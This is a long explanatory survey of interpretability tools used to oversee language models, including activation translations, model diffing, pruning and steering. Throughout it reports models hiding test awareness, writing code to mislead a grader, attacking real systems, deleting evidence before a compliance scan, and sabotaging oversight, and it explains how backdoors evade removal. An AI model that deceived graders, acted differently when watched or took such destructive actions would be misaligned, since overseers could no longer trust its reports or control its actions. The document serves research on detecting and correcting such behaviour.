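Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It makes safety tests less reliable, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during the test than in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they may also suspect one without mentioning it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, the model learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair, and researchers check whether it will blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 decided against blackmail and wrote nothing about being tested. A translation of its activations from the same run read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

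To measure this, the researchers translated the activations at 50 random points in each of the model's responses. A grading model checked each translation for references to a test, and a transcript counted if at least one of its translations contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 translations by hand and agreed with the grading model 97% of the time.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that the translations showed awareness of being tested in 16% of runs of a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, though the model never mentioned it. They showed the same awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in under 1% of ordinary conversations on Anthropic's website. The rate was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never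 mentioned a test.

These rates depend on counting a transcript if at least one of its 50 translations contains a reference. If references were independent, a rate of 26% per transcript would mean that only about 0.6% of individual translations contained one. The rule can also produce false alarms. It counted two of 50 transcripts of programming work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On the blackmail test, it missed suspicion that the model had openly written down, because 50 points in a response of several thousand tokens seldom fell near the relevant sentence. The translations of neighbouring tokens didn't contain the suspicion either.

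Researchers can't directly check what a model believes, so they changed conditions that should make it more or less suspicious of being tested. They compared tests with real use, and they steered the activations towards and away from a direction associated with testing. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run an experiment and wanted help identifying the compound. Steering changed the measured rate of suspicion as expected. The rate was never higher on the rewritten prompts than on the originals, although several of the differences were within noise.

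Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that these checks don't show that the model believes it is being tested, because an internal state that tracked artificial wording or a benchmark's format would respond in the same way. This seems right, particularly for SWE-bench, where the only sign in some translations was a remark that the task matched the benchmark's format. Even the weaker interpretation should concern overseers, because a model that internally separates tests from real use could behave differently in the two. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions. A rate of 20% does not mean that the model thinks there is a 20% chance it is being tested.

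In a related case, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, used a macro (a stored sequence of commands) in a training task that prohibited them, and added the line of code "No_macro_used=True". According to the translations, this line was a way to mislead whoever graded the task, which the model never mentioned in its written output.

### Looking for a hidden motive

The cases so far began with behaviour that somebody had already noticed. To test the tool in a full investigation, the researchers used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases in the reward models that score an AI's answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because reward models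 supposedly gave such recipes higher scores.

An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then questioned the model and examined it with various tools. The agent won if its report established that the model had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, agents with translations but no access to the training data won 12 to 15% of the time, while agents without translations won less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders helped little because their features identified individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

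At a 13% win rate, ten independent audits would have about a 75% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% at a 3% win rate. Someone would still have to work out which report was correct. A single audit that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motive, since most audits missed one that was known to be there.

When agents could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, searching worked well and translations added nothing. What the translations mentioned also depended on the layer they came from. Those from just before the middle of the network mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two-thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the general idea. An overseer who didn't know the answer in advance would not know which layer to read.

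### Invented details

The translations contain many false statements. In one, the verbaliser attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that didn't include it. In another, it named a particular historical source when the text only discussed Korean historical records in general. For Opus 4.6, the text supported about 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims that named a person or thing, and 24% of claims about specific details. The overall rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training.

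Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read translations for their themes because most false claims were at least related to the text. They also trust a claim more if it recurs. When they translated the last ten tokens of a text separately, claims that appeared at several tokens were more likely to be true. This is probably because an invented name could be any of thousands, so the same one would seldom appear twice unless something in the activations favoured it. Checking for repetition does not catch errors that the verbaliser makes every time.

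An investigator can check a claim about the text by reading the text. Overseers want claims about the model's reasoning, which are harder to check. To test whether reconstruction error could expose false claims, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the error grew. Deleting true claims increased it more on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to judge a single claim. They also tested only claims about the text.

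Šekrst and Geld explain why a false explanation can still score well. They imagine a translation that makes two claims: that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case the second could be true, false or missing without much effect on the score. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions what a reconstruction score indicates about individual claims.

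In an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a verbaliser warm-started on deliberately false summaries explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% after a normal warm start. Yet fewer than 1% of its claims about the text were accurate, compared with about 8% for the normal one. Both accuracy rates are far below those for Opus 4.6, so the result may not carry over to larger models, but it shows that variance explained doesn't measure whether a verbaliser's claims are true.

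With a sparse autoencoder, an overseer can see when a feature has no good label or when part of an activation is left unexplained. These gaps are harder to see in the verbaliser's output because it writes a fluent paragraph for every activation, including those it captures badly. Because the verbaliser is a language model, it can also fill the gaps with plausible inferences. Printing the reconstruction error beside each translation would show which activations the text captures poorly, but not which sentences are false.

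Intervening on the model is a better check. Opus 4.6 tended to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and a translation of its activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the translation to be about a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, then added the difference to the model's activations as it ran. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

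In another experiment, the model's instructions contained code that rewarded even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Odd answers became much more common when the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translation and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two versions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the translation captured what the model believed about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may simply act like a new instruction. Under either interpretation, the experiment shows that the model's internal state affects its choice, which the rebuilding score alone cannot show.

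Some of the false claims are avoidable. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a short final stage of training in which another model rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones. Accuracy improved substantially, with little loss on most other tests. When they used the same reward throughout training, the verbaliser learned to be vague instead. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, changed the target so that the verbaliser has to convey the whole range of activations that fit its text, which curbed the growth of invented details in three model families.

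Longer training does not reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved early on, but some later fell while the rebuilding score kept rising. For example, translations became worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem. This may be because describing the method is less useful for rebuilding an activation than giving more detail about the text.

### The cost of reading activations

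The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which costs half a cent at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. Translating every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens and cost $50, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for much longer transcripts. Sampling 50 points per transcript, as in the tests for evaluation awareness, would cost 25 cents, or $250,000 for the million sessions in the earlier examples.

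Training a verbaliser and reconstructor adds to the cost. For Gemma 3 27B, a mid-sized open model, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At 3 dollars per chip-hour, that is about 1,700 dollars. Training them for the largest models would cost far more.

Sampling tokens saves money but can miss brief signals. If the revealing activation occurs at only one token in a 2,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has a 2.5% chance of including it. Bazzani and Mossing averaged activations over a stretch of text and translated the average. This made it easier to detect that a model was making up a record, because the signal was present throughout the made-up passage. But a secret word that models had learned to conceal became harder to recover, because that signal was strongest at the start of the reply.

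More samples also bring more false alarms. In the test for made-up records, about 1% of translations from honest transcripts wrongly indicated a fabrication. If the errors were independent, a rule that flagged a session when any one of 50 translations indicated a fabrication would flag about 40% of honest sessions. Requiring the signal to recur would sharply reduce false alarms, but would miss cases where it appears only once.

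These costs and error rates make the tool better suited to investigating a few suspicious transcripts than to screening every transcript. Even then, reading the transcript may be enough to answer some questions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study in which investigators predicted whether changing the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Those who had translations predicted no better than those who had only read the transcript.

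### Investigating real incidents

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic initially concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. In September, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic withdrew that conclusion and acknowledged that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

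In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. In its written reasoning, the model kept describing the internet as simulated. The investigators compared this reasoning with translations of the model's activations. Of the 234 actions in which the model explicitly mentioned a simulation, 44 (19%) had translations indicating that the environment was real, and nothing in the surrounding text accounted for those translations.

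The auditors also used a second tool, the template lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words of doubt such as "probably" and "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

This could mean that the model had doubts it never wrote down, but the verbaliser might have added them itself. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw the results of its actions one at a time, they judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. A verbaliser reading an activation that encodes a working payment page could reach the same conclusion, even if the model carrying out the attack never did.

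The investigators later asked Mythos 5 whether its actions could do harm. In 103 of 2,430 answers that denied it (4%), the translations repeatedly referred to rationalisation, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". An answer counted only if such references appeared at ten or more tokens in at least three of five repeated translations. Anthropic points out that the translations may simply describe the text, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated.

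A second model, used only inside Anthropic, gave a similar result. It often answered that it would not attack a real target and then carried on with the task. The rationalisation signal appeared in 10 of 210 such answers, and in none of the answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. But if those were the 15 remaining answers to the same question, fewer than one signal would be expected among them even at the same rate of about 5%.

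Anthropic calls the translation results for Mythos 5 inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive". It learned more by rerunning parts of the transcript with altered evidence to measure what would have changed the model's behaviour, whatever it believed. Hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. A line stating outright that a host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

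Anthropic also used other methods to look for a cause. It had left some exercises out of the training for Mythos 5's final version, including impossible tasks that rewarded a model for accepting failure. A version trained on a wider set of such exercises showed less of the biased reasoning seen in the incident than the final version did. Anthropic now thinks that leaving the exercises out was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour, but it has not found a single root cause.

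## OpenAI's discovery of features that changed when a model turned harmful

In 2025, OpenAI researchers compared GPT-4o before and after further training on bad advice to find out why the training had made it malicious. From a dictionary of 2.1 million features, they picked out ten that strongly influenced the behaviour.

### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and found that the model began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. Later that year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that fine-tuning on bad advice in any of eight other areas, such as health, law and car maintenance, also caused it.

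In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked GPT-4o for ten ways to make money quickly. The original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. After OpenAI trained it on bad car-maintenance advice, its first three suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money.

To measure the effect, Wang and colleagues asked each model 44 questions and had another model count the malicious answers. Malicious answers made up 17.7% of the total after training on insecure code and about 60% after training on bad health advice. Training on correct advice in the same areas did not make the model malicious. The wrong answers about cars used in training did not mention robbing banks, so the researchers looked for the connection inside the model.

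### Comparing two versions of one model

Model diffing means comparing the insides of two models to find what differs. The name comes from the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. OpenAI's version has four steps:

1. Run the same prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning, and use a sparse autoencoder to record how strongly each feature fires on average.
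2. Subtract the "before" average from the "after" average, and rank the features by how much they rose.
3. Steer with each of the top features. If a feature causes the behaviour, adding its direction to the original model should produce the behaviour, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model should reduce it.
4. Read the passages that make the remaining features fire, and work out what they represent.

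The features can be ranked without labels. A feature that rises from 0.02 to 0.30 ranks above one that rises from 1.50 to 1.60. People have to interpret only the few features that pass the steering test, which avoids most of the labelling work described earlier.

Wang and colleagues ranked the features by their average rise across nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They steered the original GPT-4o with each one at a single fixed strength. They then tried 15 strengths for each of the 40 features that produced the most malicious answers, and used the highest strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. This gave a final list of ten features.

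| Feature | Rank by rise in activation | Malicious answers when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 57% |
| Sarcastic bad advice | 89 | 43% |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 38% |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 23% |
| "What not to do" | 340 | 15% |
| Five others, mostly about fiction, reviews and narration | 249 to 573 | 6% to 9% |

The strongest feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, including war criminals and fictional villains. In chat data, it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules. Subtracting it almost completely suppressed the malicious answers of the model trained on insecure code but was less effective on the one trained on bad legal advice.

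Wang and colleagues also tested why training would strengthen such a feature. Adding it to the original model made the model better at predicting the bad advice in every area and worse at predicting almost all the correct advice. Training can therefore fit bad car advice partly by making the model act like a villain, which also leads it to give harmful advice on other subjects, such as recommending bank robbery. Further evidence came from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. When rewarded for wrong answers, it sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found persona directions in a model before any harmful fine-tuning, which supports the idea that such training strengthens something already there.

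The first ranking covered only features whose activation rose. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the 1,000 whose activation fell most. The feature that fell furthest fires at the start of the assistant's replies and seems to represent ChatGPT's usual manner. Restoring it brought malicious answers below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherent answers also below 1%. Many of the features that worked best for repair did little to make the original model malicious when the researchers subtracted them. An investigator who looked only for features that rose, or tested candidates only by trying to cause harm, would have missed them.

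### The toxic persona as a warning sign

The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the malicious models from the others in all nine subject areas. This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI had used some of the same models to help select the feature. Two further experiments are better evidence that the feature could give early warning.

In the first experiment, Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training data. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, although the model still gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions. Malicious answers appeared only when about 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was incorrect. In the second experiment, they trained GPT-4o on programming solutions that cheated on their tests. The model again gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but the feature had become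 more active. In other tests, the model sabotaged oversight in 46% of scenarios, compared with 23% for a version trained on honest solutions.

However, the toxic persona feature was not very active in some models that became slightly malicious and rather incoherent after training on ordinary answers written by people. Wang and colleagues think this was a different effect. Monitoring one known feature can therefore catch related problems early but gives little assurance about others.

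### Repair with harmless examples

Wang and colleagues repaired the model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it again on secure code. After 120 examples, its share of malicious answers had fallen from 17.7% to 0.1%, which represented a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked nearly as well, lowering the share to 0.5% after 140 examples.

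A broader set of tests showed that the repair was incomplete. All the bad behaviours declined, but some were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature stayed above its original level. Training on another subject may mostly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, without removing the specific behaviour the model was first taught.

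Training on good examples would have repaired the model even if nobody had known about the toxic persona feature. The feature is more useful for deciding whether a model needs repair and checking whether the repair worked. Steering could also suppress the harmful behaviour, but OpenAI calls it a "blunt instrument" that can make answers incoherent.

### Most of the changes were false leads

Of the 1,000 features that rose most, 990 did not make the final list, including all nine that rose more than the toxic persona. An overseer who removed only those nine would have disabled features with no strong link to the problem and left the main cause in place. Some of the 990 may still have had small effects, because most were tried at only one strength.

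This is why a causal test has to come before any action. The test is cheap when a program can recognise the bad behaviour. With one answer per question, the two rounds of steering would require 44,000 and 26,400 answers. At 300 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost about $210 in total, plus the cost of grading. Having people study 1,000 features for ten minutes each would take 167 hours and cost about $8,300 at $50 an hour.

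The steering test can produce false positives. Testing 1,000 directions and keeping the best will probably include some flukes, and a strong push in an arbitrary direction may disturb a model's behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* therefore treats a comparison with matched random directions as mandatory. OpenAI tested both adding and subtracting directions, which offers some protection because a direction that makes one model malicious by fluke is less likely to make other models behave better when subtracted.

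The procedure also relied on 44 questions already known to bring out the behaviour, which real investigators may not have. Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only examples from the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100. A person could read 100 features in about 17 hours and would probably notice one that fires on villains. But two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000, and investigators could not have scored the steering test without a behaviour to measure.

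### Features that only look new

OpenAI used a dictionary trained on the original model, which can describe a change only in terms of features the original already had. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic, introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models at once. Each feature has a separate direction in each model. A feature appears to be new if its direction in the older model has zero length.

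Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The crosscoder marked 3,176 features as new in the chat model, but most of them were not. The method's training penalty can shrink a feature's direction to zero in the base model just because the feature is weaker there. The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with different features in the two models, which makes the chat model's version look new.

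To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues find the multiple β of a feature's contribution that best fits each model's activations, then compute:

ν = β(base) ÷ β(chat)

If the best multiples are 0.8 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model, ν is 0.8 and the feature is largely shared. A value near zero means the feature is specific to the chat model. A crosscoder that keeps only the strongest features for each batch of text, instead of penalising their size, made far fewer errors. The features it found included one for false statements by the user, such as the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, and several for different reasons to refuse a request.

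They then added supposedly new features to the base model's activations and measured how far this moved its predictions towards those of the chat model. With the improved crosscoder, the half of the features ranked as most specific to the chat model closed 50% of the gap at the start of a reply, and the other half closed 6%. With the older crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, so its ranking did not help identify causes. Over whole replies, even with the improved crosscoder, the part of the activations that the features left unexplained closed slightly more of the gap than the features did, so much of what chat training had changed was still missing from the list of features.

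### Larger changes and different models

OpenAI's method may depend on the change being small. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, tried a similar ranking on Gemma's chat training and found no interpretable features. Chat training alters a model much more than brief training on bad advice does. They suggest several possible reasons for the result, including the size of the change, a weaker autoencoder and the lack of a steering test. They had more success training an autoencoder directly on the difference between the two models' activations. It recovered 88% of the gap between the models' predictions, compared with 60% for a crosscoder.

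Crosscoders also have trouble with narrow changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a version that prioritises directions that differ between the models. On ten test models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, it reliably found directions that caused the trained behaviour. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched methods that do not use them.

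A new model often has a different design from its predecessor, so researchers can't simply subtract one model's activations from the other's. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this by reserving part of the feature dictionary for each model. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and found a Qwen feature that controls censorship and praise of the Chinese Communist Party. It appeared in all five training runs, but some narrower features on related topics appeared in only two or three. In tests on artificial data with known answers, the method found more of the real differences when it reserved space for each model, but it usually produced more false positives too.

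Most of the features identified as exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) acknowledges that one comparison can produce thousands of candidates, and recommends the method for screening. Crosscoders can also wrongly count features as shared. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), a standard crosscoder did this with many features whose directions in the two models were almost unrelated.

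As of March 2026, Anthropic had not applied this method of comparing models with different designs to frontier models. Work on comparing versions of a single model has advanced further. Jiralerspong and Bricken note that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to track how awareness of being tested emerged during training.

Simpler methods may be enough if the behaviour is already visible. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) used a language model to list differences between two models' answers to 1,000 ordinary prompts and group the recurring ones. This was competitive with comparing features. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to possible next words, which can reveal a change before it shows in the answers. The case for examining features is strongest when outputs still look normal, as in the experiment with 5% bad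 data.

### What made this case solvable

Wang and colleagues describe their investigation as relatively straightforward. They knew what the bad behaviour was, could produce it at will and had a program that recognised it. They also had a clean version of the model from just before a short period of narrow training, so the harmful change was likely to be among the largest differences between the two versions.

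The method is much less useful if either the clean version or the visible behaviour is missing. A fault already present in the "clean" version will not show up as a change. If nobody has seen the bad behaviour, the comparison still ranks the changes, but investigators can't tell which ones matter.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Dumas and colleagues, and later Jiralerspong and Bricken, suggested that model diffing might have caught the problem before release. OpenAI could have compared the update with the previous version and ranked the changes. Someone would still have had to suspect flattery, or notice a feature for it among many harmless changes, before a steering test could confirm the cause.

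## Steering or cutting away components that nobody has fully explained

OpenAI's researchers interpreted the toxic persona feature and tested its effects before concluding that it caused the harmful answers. An overseer might prefer to act sooner and disable a suspicious component without finding out what it does. Two experiments show what this can involve. In 2018, a group at New York University permanently removed neurons from image and speech networks because those neurons did almost nothing on ordinary inputs. In 2025, Anthropic temporarily suppressed some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations to test whether the model behaved well only because it recognised safety tests.

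### Removing silent neurons

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a network and gets back one with a backdoor. The customer has clean examples for checking accuracy but doesn't know the trigger. Earlier work had found that triggers activate neurons that stay silent on clean inputs, so the method removes those neurons:

1. Run the clean examples through the network and record each neuron's average activation.
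2. Remove the neuron with the lowest average and measure accuracy on the clean examples.
3. Repeat with the next-lowest neuron until accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

The first neurons removed usually matter to neither the backdoor nor the model's normal work, so nothing changes. The next are used only by the backdoor, and removing them stops the attack from working. The removal ends when it reaches neurons used for normal work and accuracy falls.

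| Backdoor | Attack success at first | After fine-tuning alone | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses make a face-recognition network see a chosen person | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| A noise makes a speech network mishear a digit as the next one | 77% | 44% | 2% |
| A sticky note makes a network misread a traffic sign | 99% | 92% | 29% |

Accuracy on clean inputs never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning alone often failed because these backdoors used neurons that are inactive on the training data, and fine-tuning hardly changes those neurons.

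Liu and colleagues also designed an attack to defeat pruning. The attacker removes the silent neurons, plants the backdoor in the neurons that remain, and puts the silent ones back as decoys. Pruning alone then had to lower the speech network's accuracy by 55% to give the protection that had previously required a 4% drop. Adding fine-tuning on clean data solved most of the problem, because it could change the neurons that the backdoor now shared with normal work. The attack's success rate fell to zero on faces and speech and to 37% on traffic signs.

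Later tests have been less encouraging. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-pruning on two models that describe images and answer questions about them. Fine-pruning brought attack success below 5% in eight of the 24 combinations of model, task and attack, and left it above 50% in twelve. When the trigger was a small patch on the image, attack success in the captioning task fell to 0.6% on one model but stayed at 97% on the other.

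*Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2025) compared six ways of removing attention heads from language models. The best method differed between backdoor triggers based on sentence structure and those based on writing style, so an overseer who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't know which method to choose.

Yang and colleagues did much better with a method based on how fine-tuning changed the weights. They fine-tune the original model for a few steps on 64 clean examples, then remove from the suspect model any main direction of change that the cleanly tuned model lacks. This reduced attack success to zero in all 24 combinations. Like OpenAI's comparison of two versions of GPT-4o, the method requires a clean earlier version of the model.

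### Suppressing test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a set of 100 invented scenarios in which it could misbehave, often for its own benefit. It misbehaved in none of them, while its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11%. But in over 80% of the scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

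Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes how researchers chose 14 directions in the model's activations that might represent this awareness. Ten were sparse-autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers recorded the model's activations on a sentence introducing a fictional scenario and on one introducing a real scenario, then subtracted one set of activations from the other.

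To suppress a direction v, they changed the activation h at every token:

h′ = h − αv

where α sets the strength. If h is (5, 4, 2), v is (0, 1, 0) and α is 3, the result is (5, 1, 2). With α at 6 it would be (5, −2, 2), which pushes the model past neutral towards the opposite of v. Ablation would set the middle number to zero instead.

| Test | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Misbehaved, with suppression |
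|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In one scenario, the model had been sharing a company's techniques with students, and a maintenance window gave it a chance to delete the evidence before a compliance scan. It refused without steering, but with one of the directions suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. The model hadn't mentioned a test when it refused, so it may have been influenced by a suspicion of being tested that it didn't write down.

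Longer conversations with an auditing model gave similar results. When the "fake or suspicious content" feature was suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", even as it wrote that this broke the rules. In another conversation, it kept a mine at full production after being informed that the runoff was poisoning villagers. Most of the added misbehavior was compliance with harmful instructions rather than pursuit of the model's own goals.

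As a control, the researchers also suppressed ten random features at the same strength. None caused a misaligned action in 1,000 runs, 100 scenarios for each feature. The most effective direction caused misaligned actions in eight or nine of 100 runs, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison is less exact for the four directions made from prompts, because the researchers did not match their size to that of the random features.

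The experiment is good evidence that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on these representations. The 8 or 9% misbehaviour rate comes from the most damaging of 14 directions on scenarios built to tempt the model, so it doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real situations. Suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning. When it deleted the files, it didn't discuss the ethics, which Anthropic says is unusual when models misbehave without steering. The result doesn't imply deliberate deception either, because recognising a test could remind the model of its principles.

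An earlier version of the model was more sensitive to suppression and in some cases misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that the model's behavior had improved during training partly because of test awareness and partly for other reasons.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 with a better-matched control: directions made from harmless pairs of sentences, such as one about a train arriving and one about it leaving. Suppressing one of the test-awareness directions made the model moderately more likely to cooperate with misuse and harmful operator instructions. The other directions and the controls had much smaller effects, and rates of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero.

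The near-zero result for blackmail is less reassuring than it looks, because the model may still have behaved well on the suspicion that it was being tested. With suppression, it almost never mentioned a test, but signs of awareness remained fairly common when Anthropic used another model to interpret its activations.

### Rare abilities look like silent components

Fine-pruning removes neurons with a low average activation on clean examples, but neurons for rare, useful abilities also have low averages. Suppose a component helps a model answer questions about an uncommon drug interaction and is active on 0.1% of requests. In a clean test of 1,000 items, it would be active on one item on average, with a 37% chance of being active on none (0.999^1000). If removing it makes the model fail one item, accuracy falls by 0.1 percentage points. Nobody would notice, because the sampling error is about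 one point for a model that gets 90% of the items right. In a million real requests, the component would be active on 1,000, and the model might get all of them wrong without it.

Ranking by average activation adds to the problem. If the component has an activation of 5 on one item and 0 on the other 999, its average is 0.005. Fine-pruning would remove it before a component with a constant activation of 0.01. Fine-tuning afterwards is unlikely to restore the ability unless the clean data includes questions that need it.

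A backdoor that affects 100 sessions in a million is just as easy to miss on the clean test. An overseer who removed both components would prevent up to 100 bad sessions and spoil up to 1,000 useful answers. That might be justified if the bad sessions were dangerous enough. But Liu and colleagues had to remove 68 to 82% of the neurons in one layer before the backdoors failed in the networks they studied. Removing that many from a general-purpose language model could destroy many rare abilities.

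An experiment by Merullo and colleagues supports this concern. Removing little-used directions from a model's weights spared its logical reasoning but badly damaged its recall of some rare facts. Goodfire's pruning did little harm on average, but it selected different neurons for each token, which permanent removal can't do.

An overseer with a log of real requests can run a much better test by selecting the requests that activated the component and comparing the model's answers with and without it. If 1,000 out of a million requests activated it, generating the 2,000 answers would cost $6 at 300 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens, though somebody would have to judge whether the differences matter. If none of the million requests activated the component, it probably activates on fewer than three in a million requests, and removing it would affect few users. This assumes that future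 requests resemble the logged ones, but Paulo and colleagues found that features that never fire on one collection of text may fire on another.

### When other components do the same work

A component can also look useless because the model has a substitute for it. If either of two components is enough to produce a correct answer, removing one changes nothing, but removing both destroys the ability. An overseer who tests components one at a time would wrongly conclude that both can be removed. For the same reason, a harmful behaviour might survive the removal of a component that contributes to it.

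*ToxScreen* (2026), a study of backdoors in six language models, tested whether redundancy could help a defender. Training on varied text should give a model many routes to the same general skill, while brief fine-tuning might confine a backdoor to a few components. If so, heavy pruning should destroy the backdoor before it destroys the model's general skills.

Removing components worked against one kind of backdoor, whose trigger made models comply with harmful requests about 21% of the time. Removing half the attention heads cut this to 10%, and removing half the MLP layers (which contain the neurons) cut it to 7%. The models kept about 75% of their original score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Because guessing scores about 0.25, a fall from 0.58 to 0.44 removes more than 40% of a model's score above guessing.

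Pruning failed to remove a backdoor that made models write negatively. Removing half the components cut the backdoor's success rate from 46% to about 26%, with a similar loss in exam scores. When 90% were removed, exam scores were no better than guessing, yet the backdoor worked 61 to 81% of the time. The researchers didn't trace how it survived. Other components may have compensated for the ones removed, or the backdoor may have been spread across the network from the start.

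### Side effects of steering

Steering leaves every component in place, but changing the activations at one layer affects all the later ones. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured the effects on three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each model towards one behaviour at a time, such as thoroughness or taking the initiative, and had another model score its answers on 67 behaviours.

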